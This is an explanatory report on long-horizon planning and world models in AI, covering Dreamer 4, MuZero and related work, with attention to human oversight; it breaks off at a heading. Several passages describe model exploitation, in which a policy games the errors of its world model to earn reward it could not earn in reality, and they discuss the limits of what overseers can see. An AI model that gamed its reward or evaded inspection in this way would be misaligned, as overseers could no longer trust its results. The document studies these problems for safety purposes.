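# Long-horizon planning and world models in AI, and what they mean for human oversight

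## Planning horizons, world models and the case for them as the next step

Long-horizon planning is the ability of an AI system to pursue a goal over many steps. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. The two are linked because a system with a distant goal needs some way, built in or learned, to tell which actions lead to it. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), robotics and video generation have worked on both for decades. Since 2025, several of the best-known among them have called world models the next step for AI, beyond the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

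Long-horizon planning and world models both matter for oversight, meaning people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, correct it and stop it. When a system works towards a goal over hundreds of steps, each action can look harmless even though nobody would approve the whole sequence. World models add to this difficulty because better predictions make agents more capable. They also offer some help, because people can, at least in principle, inspect a prediction before the system acts.

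### The loop of state, observation and action

Suppose a driver is backing a trailer into a narrow driveway. The *state* of the scene at any moment includes the positions and angles of the car and trailer, their speed, the slope of the ground, and the bicycle lying in the grass behind them. The driver never sees all of this. Her *observations* are limited to what the mirrors show. When she turns the wheel (an *action*), the car and trailer move into a new state, the mirrors show something new, and she acts again.

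Reinforcement learning textbooks have for decades called this loop a "partially observable Markov decision process". In World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), Fei-Fei Li traces the technical meaning of "world model" to it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the loop with two probability distributions. The next state s′ follows p(s′ | s, a), which depends on the present state s and the action a. The observation o follows p(o | s), which depends on the state. The observation usually leaves out part of the state, in this case the bicycle.

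A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action, and today it is usually a neural network. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of each action a given the task g and the history h of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The driver's practised reflex for straightening a drifting trailer is a policy, even if she cannot explain it.

A world model instead predicts what the agent will observe next if it takes action a, written p(o′ | h, a) in the same notation. It does not recommend an action. Some definitions are broader. Zhu's, for example, also includes models that learn from video with no record of anyone's actions. Such a model predicts how scenes tend to unfold, averaged over whatever the people in the video were doing, but an agent needs to know what will happen if it takes a particular action.

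Many world models work with a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, instead of images. An encoder network compresses the history into z, and the model predicts the next z. Zhu warns against confusing z with s, the state of the environment. The latent state contains only what the network has kept of s, and good prediction alone does not force the network to keep what matters. In the extreme case, the encoder outputs the same constant for every scene, so the model's predictions of the next z are always right but useless. People also cannot read z directly, so an overseer may learn very little from this kind of world model even when it is accurate.

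A *rollout* is a sequence of states produced step by step, either in the real environment or inside a world model. Each real attempt at the driveway is one rollout. If the driver stops and imagines a sharp left turn folding the trailer against the bumper, that is also a rollout, but it does no damage.

### What people use a world model for

The most direct use of a world model is to plan at the moment of decision. Suppose the goal is a picture of the parked trailer. The encoder turns the present view into one latent state and the goal picture into another. The planner then searches over sequences of H actions, runs each through the world model, and keeps the sequence whose final predicted state is closest to the goal state. It carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and searches again. Control engineers call this model predictive control, and they used it with hand-written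 equations long before learned models were available.

Replanning complicates oversight because the system will mostly discard any planned sequence that a person approves. After one action it makes a new plan, which may differ from the approved one.

Imagination training uses the world model earlier, before the agent acts in the real world. The policy proposes an action, the world model supplies the next latent state, a learned predictor supplies the reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy on the resulting rollouts. This can greatly reduce the need for real interaction, which is slow and breaks things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) cites UniSim, a simulator trained on images, robot data and navigation data. Policies trained purely in UniSim worked in the real world without further training.

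Once trained, such a policy can act without any search. Zhu describes the optimisation as "amortized into the policy parameters". Because the foresight was applied during training, the policy need not predict a trajectory when it acts, so an overseer may have none to inspect.

World models are also used to evaluate other systems. People run candidate policies inside the model and reject those with bad predicted consequences before any robot or car moves. The Shanghai team cite ReSim, a driving simulator designed to fix a weakness in earlier driving world models, which tend to fail on hazardous or inexpert driving if they learn only from safe expert drivers. Safety tests need to cover that kind of driving. SIMPLER, a set of carefully constructed simulated scenes with no learned dynamics, gave results that correlated strongly with the performance of real robots, so the problem is with situations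 missing from a learned model's training data rather than with simulated testing in general.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

The *planning horizon*, H in the planner's search, is the number of steps ahead a system predicts or searches when it chooses an action. Two other quantities are also called horizons.

The *training horizon* is how far back in a run the training process credits a later reward to earlier actions. Often a discount factor sets it. With a factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action still counts towards that action at 37 percent of its value; with a factor of 0.9 it counts for practically nothing. The *time horizon* is a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. (The measured values come later, with the agents that METR tested.)

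These come apart all the time. Consider behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the actions that people took in recorded demonstrations. Each example asks only for the next action, so no reward reaches back and the training horizon is nil. The network does not search ahead, so its planning horizon is nil as well. Yet if the demonstrations show people finishing hour-long jobs, the cloned policy may finish some of them too, because the long-range purpose was already in the demonstrations. (It may also fail badly. Zhu notes that small mistakes carry such a policy into situations that its demonstrators never got into, where it makes larger ones.)

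Conversely, a planner that looks ten steps ahead can keep working for a thousand steps by replanning. Steps can also vary in size. In hierarchical planning, a high-level policy chooses sub-goals and a low-level policy carries them out. The Shanghai team describes this as replacing H small actions with a far smaller number, K, of larger commitments. A plan of five sub-goals such as "get the trailer past the gatepost" extends much further ahead than a plan of fifty adjustments to the wheel angle.

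So it matters which horizon a safety argument is about. Capping the planning horizon limits how far ahead an agent searches, but it doesn't change what the policy learned in training, so it may not rule out long-range schemes. An eight-hour time horizon describes the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long they take people, not how far ahead the agent plans. The agent may do no explicit search at all, and it may finish such a task in twenty minutes.

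### How errors grow along a rollout

The main reason not to look very far ahead is that a world model, after its first step, takes its own output as input. From then on, it predicts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

Two quantities bound the error in a model's prediction after H steps. Let e be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct starting point. Let L, the sensitivity, be the largest factor by which one step of the model stretches the distance between two nearby states. After one step, the prediction is off by at most e. The second step stretches that error to at most L·e and adds a new error of at most e, for a total of at most e + L·e. After H steps, the bound is e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)), which equals e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1) when L is not 1, and e times H when it is.

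The trailer gives a feel for L. Pulled forwards, a trailer swings back into line behind the car, so small errors shrink and L is below 1. Pushed backwards it does the opposite: a slight angle becomes a bigger one, and L is above 1. Between the two lies something like pacing out a distance with closed eyes, where old errors stay the same size while new ones keep arriving. With a one-step error of 0.01 (a centimetre, if the unit is the metre), the bound comes to:

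| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

At five steps the three columns hardly differ. At fifty, the same one-centimetre model is still accurate to within ten centimetres in the stable case, but in the unstable case the bound allows an error of more than eleven metres, which is too loose to be useful. Halving the one-step error doubles the number of steps before the bound reaches its old size when L is 1, but adds only about seven steps when L is 1.1. These figures are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. Even so, the way the bound grows explains why planners that replan after every action can work with mediocre models, because they act only on the early part of each prediction.

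A planner makes the problem worse in a way the formula doesn't capture. People usually estimate e on situations like those in the training data, but a planner searches thousands of action sequences for the one with the best predicted result, and some look best only because the model is wrong about them. This is called *model exploitation*. The Shanghai team use an older name for it, "hallucinating value", and propose measuring it as the gap between a policy's reward over H steps in the model and its reward over H steps in reality. They expect that gap to grow as rollouts move beyond the training data.

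They also review remedies. Predicting in latent states drops irrelevant visual detail, which leaves less to get wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble (several models that learn separately) serves as a warning. Short rollouts and sub-goals bring the prediction back to real observations at intervals. They conclude that "none eliminates the problem". Overseers who check a plan using the planner's own world model will also see the same flattering prediction.

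### The idea from 1943 to 2018

In 1943, before researchers built world models with neural networks, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, which let them try out an action internally before taking it.

Two learned versions appeared in 1990. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, an agent acted, used the outcome both to learn directly and to improve a model, and planned with that model, all in a single loop. This let it get many practice steps out of one real one. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of earlier inputs, to predict what an agent would observe next, and used the predictions to train the agent. The term "world model" became popular again in 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber built agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play a video game using such a model. In their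 best-known demonstration, they trained the policy entirely inside the model's simulated "dream" of the game, then moved it to the game itself.

By then all the parts described above existed: a latent state, a learned predictor, and a policy trained on the predictor's output. Since then, mostly the scale has changed, along with the number of different things people call a world model.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

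In an essay for World Labs, Li tries to clear up that last problem. She calls "world model" "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today", and sorts the systems by which part of the loop they output.

A renderer outputs observations, as pixels for people to look at. Google's Genie 3, which generates an explorable scene frame by frame, is one of her examples. Renderers aim at looking right, and Li is blunt about the limits: the buildings in a generated drone shot may be flawless from above and fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. A simulator outputs state, with geometry and physics that a computer program can calculate with. A planner outputs actions, given an observation and a goal. (By the definitions used here a planner of that kind is a policy, and it may or may not have a world model inside it.)

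Li thinks the simulator matters most of the three. She argues that geometry and dynamics determine both how things look and what actions do, so a model that masters simulation can be made to render and plan, while mastering rendering alone doesn't enable a model to simulate or plan. Her company, World Labs, sells a product that is partly a simulator, which is a reason to read her ranking with some care. She also lists obstacles. Three-dimensional data with physical annotations are orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and generated geometry can look correct even when surfaces pass through each other or the scale is wrong.

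The Shanghai team object that this scheme classifies outputs without describing the model that produces them. They argue that one internal representation can yield pixels, state vectors or proposed actions, depending on how it is used. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 already does roughly this, using a single architecture to generate video in one mode, predict the results of actions in another and produce actions in a third. The team therefore add a second axis for how a system represents the world, whether in pixels, latent states or explicit three-dimensional structure.

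The point holds and matters in practice, though it does little to refute Li. She herself calls the three categories "projections of a single underlying understanding" and expects them to merge, and the Shanghai team later describe the two schemes as complementary. In *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Li argued that "the governance requirements are very different" for the three functions. That is sensible as far as harm goes. A bad renderer spoils a film, while a bad planner can drive a forklift into someone. Russell Wald, the institute's executive director, said in the same interview that such errors "can injure, destroy property, or cost lives". An inspector, though, needs the other scheme, because whether people can spot a mistake in a system's predictions depends on whether those predictions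 exist as pictures, as geometry or only as a latent state. And if one backbone can both render and plan, a rule that attaches to the output will need reapplying each time someone changes the mode.

### Whether world models are the next step

Much of the case for world models comes from two companies. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left his post as chief AI scientist at Meta in late 2025 because he thought the leading laboratories' focus on language models would lead to a dead end. He started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Bezos Expeditions and Nvidia. The company does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, LeCun's stated aim is to build systems that "have persistent memory, can reason,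 and can plan complex action sequences".

LeCun's notion of a world model is narrower than Li's. In a podcast interview quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), he complained that the term was "quickly becoming a buzzword" and defined a world model as what enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He holds that such a model should predict in latent space and that generating pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail. A later section covers his planning architecture, which searches over predicted latent futures. The Shanghai team partly agrees with him. They accept that perfect pictures are the wrong goal, but argue that trying to reconstruct the scene reveals what the latent state has lost, which gives an overseer reason to side with them on reconstruction.

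Li founded World Labs with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner in 2024. Its first product, Marble, turns text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes that a user can explore and download. The company's list of posts, *Research & Insights*, reports that it bought SceniX in July 2026 to extend its work into robotics and released a new model, Atlas, on 12 November. Between those dates, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD. The deal is expected to close by the end of 2026 if regulators approve. The price is about $8.2 billion in shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. That price is stronger evidence of high expectations for world models than of results.

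Li is betting on world models because language models learn the statistics of words, and she thinks text is the wrong material for learning about a physical world governed by space, time and force. "Language gave machines a way to talk about that world," she writes, but they will come to understand it and act in it through world models. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same point to the Associated Press using the example of picking up a coffee mug. The task involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the mug, which is "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence".

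David Silver and Richard Sutton reach a similar position through a different argument. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that human-written data will not improve AI much more, and that agents should learn mostly from their own long-running interaction with an environment. In the essay, a world model is one way for such an agent to check its plans against reality. Their objection is to the source of the data, so an agent that works only in software could satisfy it.

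On the other side are those who think that language models, once people train them to act, acquire what they need without a separate component. Zhu gives the cleanest version. Write out an agent's run as one long sequence: task, observation, action, observation, action. Now train a language model in the usual way to predict each next token (the word-pieces in which it reads and writes). Whenever the next item is an action, the model is learning a policy. Whenever it is an observation, the model is learning what the last action led to, and so it is learning a world model. In symbols, with a for the action and o′ for the observation that follows:

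p(a, o′ | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g)

The first factor on the right is a policy and the second is a world model. One network can learn both "without requiring separate models or explicitly distinct learning objectives". Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point about today's systems when she told Scientific American that "the LLM already has a very good world model", although researchers cannot yet explain how it works.

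Neither claims that the question is settled. Kanazawa adds that current models cannot continuously update their understanding as new input arrives, and she doubts that artificial general intelligence is possible until someone solves that. Zhu cautions that predicting plausible sequences is different from predicting the results of actions, and that ordinary language training "does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions". Some researchers have responded by training a language model as a separate simulator of, say, web pages, which an agent can consult before clicking. Others include the same prediction task in the agent's own training.

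Results from robotics also give world models mixed support. Fast-WAM, a robot model, is trained to predict future video frames and actions together, but in use it predicts only actions. It performs about as well as models that predict both. If this holds more widely, much of the value of world modelling comes from training rather than from looking ahead during use. Zhu's explanation is that predicting images gives the network far more to learn from in each example, because a robot arm's action may be seven numbers, while the next camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. This supports the world-model camp on training but weakens its case for a separate component that predicts at the time of action.

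Current evidence favours language models for long-horizon planning. Li concedes that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the last two years took place in constrained laboratory setups with "short task horizons". Zhu observes that many world-model systems are closer to quick reaction than to deliberation, while language models have shown they can break a complex task into parts and weigh alternative strategies. Researchers have begun to try general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude, as robot controllers. The case for a dedicated world model is much stronger for tasks that depend on contact, force and geometry, such as lifting a mug, where a language model's ability to describe the object is little help.

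Part of the dispute may turn out to be about whether an agent's world model should be a separate component. A theorem on general agents, which a later section sets out, implies that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of many-step goals must contain a world model, whether or not anyone built one in. Having a separate model still matters a great deal for oversight, because people can give it a hypothetical action and read its prediction before the agent does anything. When the same knowledge is in a language model's weights, they have to extract it from the text the model writes as it works or from its internal activity.

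## How Dreamer 4 learns to act inside a predicted world

Dreamer 4 is an agent from Google DeepMind that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up a landscape of blocks and make things from what they find. It learned from recordings of people playing and then practised inside its own world model, so it never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested it on finding a diamond.

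Players start that task with nothing. They cut down a tree, turn the wood into planks and sticks, build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. They use the stone to make a pickaxe that can mine iron ore, then smelt the ore in a furnace to make the iron pickaxe they need to mine a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at the game's rate of 20 per second.

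### DreamerV3 and practice in the real game

The previous version, DreamerV3, had already found diamonds without human recordings. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three neural networks, which learn at the same time. A world model predicts the outcomes of actions, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor picks the actions. The world model learned from the agent's play in the game, while the actor and critic learned from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, less than a second of game time. During play, the actor chose each action "without lookahead".

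Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, that every DreamerV3 agent they trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. That took nine days on one graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which first copied human players and then practised in the game, had needed 720 GPUs for nine days. But DreamerV3 played under easier conditions, because blocks broke faster and it could craft an item with a single command instead of moving a cursor through menus.

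A hundred million steps is about 1,400 hours of play, most of it by an agent that was still bad at the game. Playing badly does no harm in Minecraft, but a half-trained robot can break things or hurt someone. Dreamer 4 does none of this practice in the game and learns from a fixed set of recordings instead.

### Learning to predict video

The first training phase produces the world model from 2,541 hours of gameplay by contractors. OpenAI had collected this data for VPT, including a record of every key press and mouse movement.

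A network called the tokenizer learns to compress each frame of the video from about 690,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers. During training, Hafner and colleagues hide a random share of each image, up to 90 percent, so the network has to learn how the parts of a scene fit together. A decoder turns the compressed frames back into pictures, which will matter for oversight.

A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It has 1.6 billion of the system's 2 billion parameters. Through diffusion training, it learns to recover real frames that have been mixed with random noise. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up over several passes.

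Many diffusion models output the difference between the clean frame and the noise, which works well for a picture or clip generated in one go. But noise is grainy, so the network's output has to be grainy too, and it contains small mistakes in the fine detail. When a model generates video frame by frame, these mistakes build up. Dreamer 4's network outputs the clean frame instead. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this is easier to get right because a clean frame has a regular structure, unlike noise.

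The measurements support predicting clean frames, whatever the reason. The finished model scores 57 on a measure of how far generated videos differ from real ones, where lower is better. The same design with the usual target scores 124. In an earlier, smaller configuration, switching the model's output to clean frames lowered the score only from 329 to 326. The score fell to 151 when the researchers also measured the training error on clean frames.

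The model has to generate every frame the policy practises on, so the number of passes per frame determines whether imagination training is practical. With 64 passes per frame, the starting design produced 0.8 frames a second on one GPU. Cutting the passes to four made it about eleven times faster but badly degraded the video, raising the score from 306 to 875 (lower is better). The solution was to give the network the size of each cleaning step as an input, and to train it so that one large step ends where two half-size steps would. Four passes then gave a score of 329, close to the original quality. With further changes to the architecture, the finished model runs at 21 frames a second, slightly faster than the game.

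At that speed people can play inside the model, which is a good way to find its mistakes. Hafner and colleagues had a player attempt 16 tasks there, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft world model. After a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built would appear. But Dreamer 4's model retains only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into something else.

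The model also needs few recorded actions. When it was trained on all the video but only 100 hours of key presses and mouse movements, it improved 85 percent as much on one measure of image accuracy as it did with all the actions, and just as much on another. Later models might therefore learn mostly from ordinary web video, which doesn't come with recorded actions.

### Adding a policy and a reward predictor

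In the second phase, the researchers turn the world model into an agent. They give it one of 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore" or "craft furnace", and attach two small output networks, called heads. The policy head learns to predict what the human players did next while working on that task. The reward head learns to predict when the task is complete, using the event log that came with the recordings. At this point the policy has been trained only by behaviour cloning, which means it can only copy people.

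Two design choices keep the task from distorting the world model's predictions. First, the heads can read the world model's internal state, but information about the task cannot flow back into the world model. Otherwise the network might learn that diamonds tend to appear whenever the task is to find one, whatever the player does. Second, the policy trains on stretches of play in which someone completes a task, while the world model trains on evenly sampled play, because training it on successes alone would make its predictions too optimistic.

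### Practising in imagination

The third phase is imagination training, which runs without the game. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy head generates the actions, the dynamics model generates the frames, and the reward head predicts the rewards. The main network stays frozen, so training changes only the policy head and a new value head, which estimates the rewards still to come, including those after the rollout ends.

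Training needs a target for what each imagined moment is worth. Leaving out a factor that handles the end of an episode, the target is

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}]

where r_t is the predicted reward at step t, v_t is the value head's estimate, and γ is the discount factor, 0.997. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the value head and how much on the rewards predicted later in the rollout. If R_t is higher than v_t, things went better than expected and training makes the action more likely. If it is lower, training makes the action less likely. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the difference and ignores its size, so that tasks with large rewards do not drown out the others.

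### The diamond test

Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, starting in random worlds with an empty inventory. The agents saw only the screen and used only a mouse and keyboard. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item. The three middle columns show behaviour-cloning agents. One started from an untrained network, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

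| Item | VPT | Cloning, untrained start | Cloning, Gemma 3 | Cloning, world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
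| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, Dreamer 4 is the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone. The abstract omits the success rate, which was seven in 1,000 episodes. The difference between seven successes and zero is unlikely to be luck, but with so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 percent. The successful runs took 20.7 minutes on average, close to the human figure.

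Dreamer 4 did better than a version of VPT that learned from 270,000 hours of web video, about a hundred times as much data as Dreamer 4 used. But that version of VPT had no practice in the game. After 194,000 hours of practice, VPT found diamonds and made diamond pickaxes.

In the iron pickaxe row, starting from the world model instead of an untrained network raises Dreamer 4's success rate from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, before any practice in imagination. Imagination training then raises it to 29.0 percent and cuts the average time from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. It adds nothing at the early milestones, which the cloned policy already reaches almost every time. So learning to predict video contributes at least as much as the imagined practice. This fits the Fast-WAM robotics result in the previous section.

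### How much of the long horizon is the agent's own

Dreamer 4's policy head picks each action without searching, so its planning horizon during play is zero, even in a run of more than 20,000 actions.

Its training horizon is short too. With a discount of 0.997, the weights on future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333 steps, which is 17 seconds of play. A reward one minute away is worth less than 3 percent of its full value, and one 20,000 steps away is worth almost nothing. The agent's memory is even shorter, at 192 frames or 9.6 seconds, so if it walks away from its furnace, it soon has no record of where the furnace is.

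During the test, Dreamer 4 follows a fixed list of 25 instructions, which the researchers wrote and put in order. The list begins with mining ten logs and crafting 20 planks, continues through the three pickaxes, and ends with an open-ended instruction to mine diamonds. A successful run averages about 1,000 actions, or 50 seconds, per instruction. The agent itself finds trees, digs to the ore, works the crafting menu and survives monsters, although it learned much of this by copying people.

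An ablation gives some idea of how much the instructions matter. When the researchers removed the task input from the cloned agent that starts from the world model, its success rate fell from 89.4 to 38.4 percent for the stone pickaxe and from 16.9 to 0.1 percent for the iron pickaxe. The measure is imperfect because the change affects training as well as the test. The fairest test would give the full agent a single instruction, to find a diamond, but none of the agents in the comparison ran that way. Hafner and colleagues conclude that Dreamer 4 learned "successful long-horizon strategies", which seems too generous for an agent that receives its strategy as a list. They do name discovering sub-goals automatically as future work.

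DreamerV3 is a better example of an agent with a long horizon of its own. It was given no list and had to discover the sequence of 12 items from sparse rewards, with the same discount and imagined rollouts of only 16 steps. Evidently, an agent can learn a long chain of behaviour from short predictions when there are rewards along the way. This is a concern for proposals to make agents safer by shortening their training horizon, which a later section covers.

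### When the model is wrong in the policy's favour

A policy trained in imagination can learn to exploit the world model's errors, a problem known as model exploitation. Suppose one policy digs a staircase and finds a diamond in 2 percent of runs, both in the model and in the real game. Another policy opens the inventory and wiggles the cursor, because the model sometimes turns a blurred item into a diamond. This works in 10 percent of imagined runs but never in the real game. Reinforcement learning inside the model would favor the second policy. Hafner and colleagues describe no such case, but they report inventory errors among the model's flaws.

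*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a definition. Let J_real(π) be the average discounted reward of policy π in the real environment, and J_model(π) its average in the world model. The model is exploitable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

A model is safe by this definition if it ranks every pair of policies correctly, even if its errors are large, but a single reversed pair makes even a very accurate model unsafe. The paper proves that, when the set of possible policies is large, some reversal is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies in their true order or ranks them all equally. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that reversals can be avoided. Tolerating small reversals helps more, and the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which a model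 meets this weaker standard.

The theorem shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Skills that Dreamer 4 practised in the model carried over to the real game, which suggests that a policy can avoid serious exploitation in practice. The published results don't include the gap between imagined and real reward, which would be a direct check.

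Researchers have several ways to limit the damage. One method, MOPO, reduces the agent's reward wherever an ensemble of models is uncertain. If the predicted reward is 1.0, the uncertainty 0.4 and the penalty weight 2, the agent receives only 0.2. A related method, MOReL, ends the imagined run with a bad score when the models disagree too much. Both depend on the models being uncertain where they are likely to be wrong. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on a third method, COMBO, that found uncertainty estimates unreliable enough to hurt performance in some settings. It also warns that estimates can be right on average but wrong where it matters, on the plans an optimiser selects.

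Dreamer 4 keeps the policy close to human behaviour. Before imagination training begins, the researchers save a frozen copy of the cloned policy. Training then penalises the new policy for differing from the copy, most steeply for actions the copy would almost never take. This works because the world model was trained on many examples of common human actions and their results, and its predictions are least reliable for actions nobody tried. The drawback is that the agent will rarely discover a strategy very different from anything in the recordings.

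Neither remedy helps with harms that the reward leaves out. SafeDreamer, which builds on the Dreamer design, separately predicts safety costs, such as those for collisions, and trains the policy to seek reward while keeping the predicted total cost within a budget. Such a budget usually limits the average cost. An average of 0.1 per run permits a cost of 10 in one run out of a hundred if the other runs have none. Wang and colleagues point out that real costs can exceed the world model's predictions, and that a budget cannot cover a hazard nobody specified.

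### Successors in 2026

Much of the 2026 work applies imagination training to robots and focuses on making the world model reliable enough to train in. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes PlayWorld, which learns its model from a robot's undirected play and improves the robot's real-world performance. The survey also covers WoVR, whose developers consider the simulator's reliability the main bottleneck and improve the model and the policy together.

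A fixed world model goes out of date as the policy changes. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), such a model fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits, and World-VLA-Loop corrects this by feeding the new policy's rollouts back into the model's training. These rollouts can correct the model only if they show what really happened, so this method requires some of the real-world trials that Dreamer 4 avoided. Hafner and colleagues, who developed Dreamer 4, suggest adding small amounts of corrective data from real interaction.

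Other projects change what the policy is rewarded for. *DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot policy in imagined practice for matching expert demonstrations, which keeps it near human behaviour from the start. On a benchmark of five robot tasks in a row, the policy completed 2.52 on average, compared with 2.34 for a comparable earlier agent.

Nobody appears to have improved on Dreamer 4 in Minecraft under the same conditions. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) reports on an agent called Mirror, which made an iron pickaxe in 8.6 percent of episodes under DreamerV3's shorter test. DreamerV3 made one in 1.7 percent after a similar 10 million steps. Neither agent found a diamond at that stage. Mirror's figures aren't directly comparable with Dreamer 4's because Mirror's training included play in the game.

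Language models have gone much further in Minecraft using a different method. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) covers the whole game, which ends with killing a dragon. It also cites a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon by calling 37 high-level tools. With such tools, the model avoids most of the mouse and keyboard work that takes up Dreamer 4's 20,000 actions, so the two results measure different skills. The language model results are stronger evidence about agents that have to choose their own sub-goals.

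### What overseers can and cannot see

Dreamer 4's approach makes training clearly safer. No half-trained agent acts in the world, and the decoder can turn the imagined runs from latent states into video. Before deployment, people can watch what the policy is practising, look for rewards it gets by exploiting the world model, or take the controls and try an action the policy avoided.

An overseer can learn much less from those runs about why the finished agent acts as it does. A policy trained in imagination can act without using the world model, and Wang and colleagues add that it can keep biases it learned there. Dreamer 4 is slightly unusual because its policy head sits on top of the world model and reads its internal state at every step. The policy still uses the model's description of the present, but it no longer generates a future and compares outcomes, so if the agent turns left in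 a cave, an overseer has no imagined left turn to inspect.

An overseer could forecast the agent's behaviour by starting the world model from the current frame and letting the policy act inside it. This might give enough warning to stop a bad action. However, the agent would not choose its actions based on this forecast, and any error in the world model that had misled the policy in training would also affect the forecast.

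The list of 25 instructions is the easiest part of Dreamer 4 to oversee. People wrote it, anyone can read it, and overseers can halt the agent or change the next instruction between steps. If later versions discover their own sub-goals, as Hafner and colleagues hope, overseers will lose that control unless the agent outputs its sub-goals in a form that people can check.

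## How MuZero, V-JEPA 2 and GRASP search predicted futures

Dreamer 4 uses its world model only during training, while other systems search a world model every time they choose an action. This is attractive for oversight because people might be able to inspect the several futures the system compares before it acts, or change what counts as a good one. Whether they can depends on what the predictions contain and how the search uses them.

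### MuZero's three functions

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through possible moves. Its programmers had given it the rules, so it could work out exactly which position each move led to. In MuZero, its successor, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a learned model made of three functions:

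- The representation function h turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a latent state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state: r^k, s^k = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy p (a probability for each action) and a value v (the total reward still to come): p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

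MuZero trains its three networks together on the agent's own games. For each stretch of recorded play, training feeds the real actions into the model for five steps and corrects its outputs at each step. The predicted reward should match the reward the agent received, the predicted value should match how the game turned out, and the predicted policy should match the moves the search preferred. Training does not require the latent state to resemble the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

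### A two-step search with invented numbers

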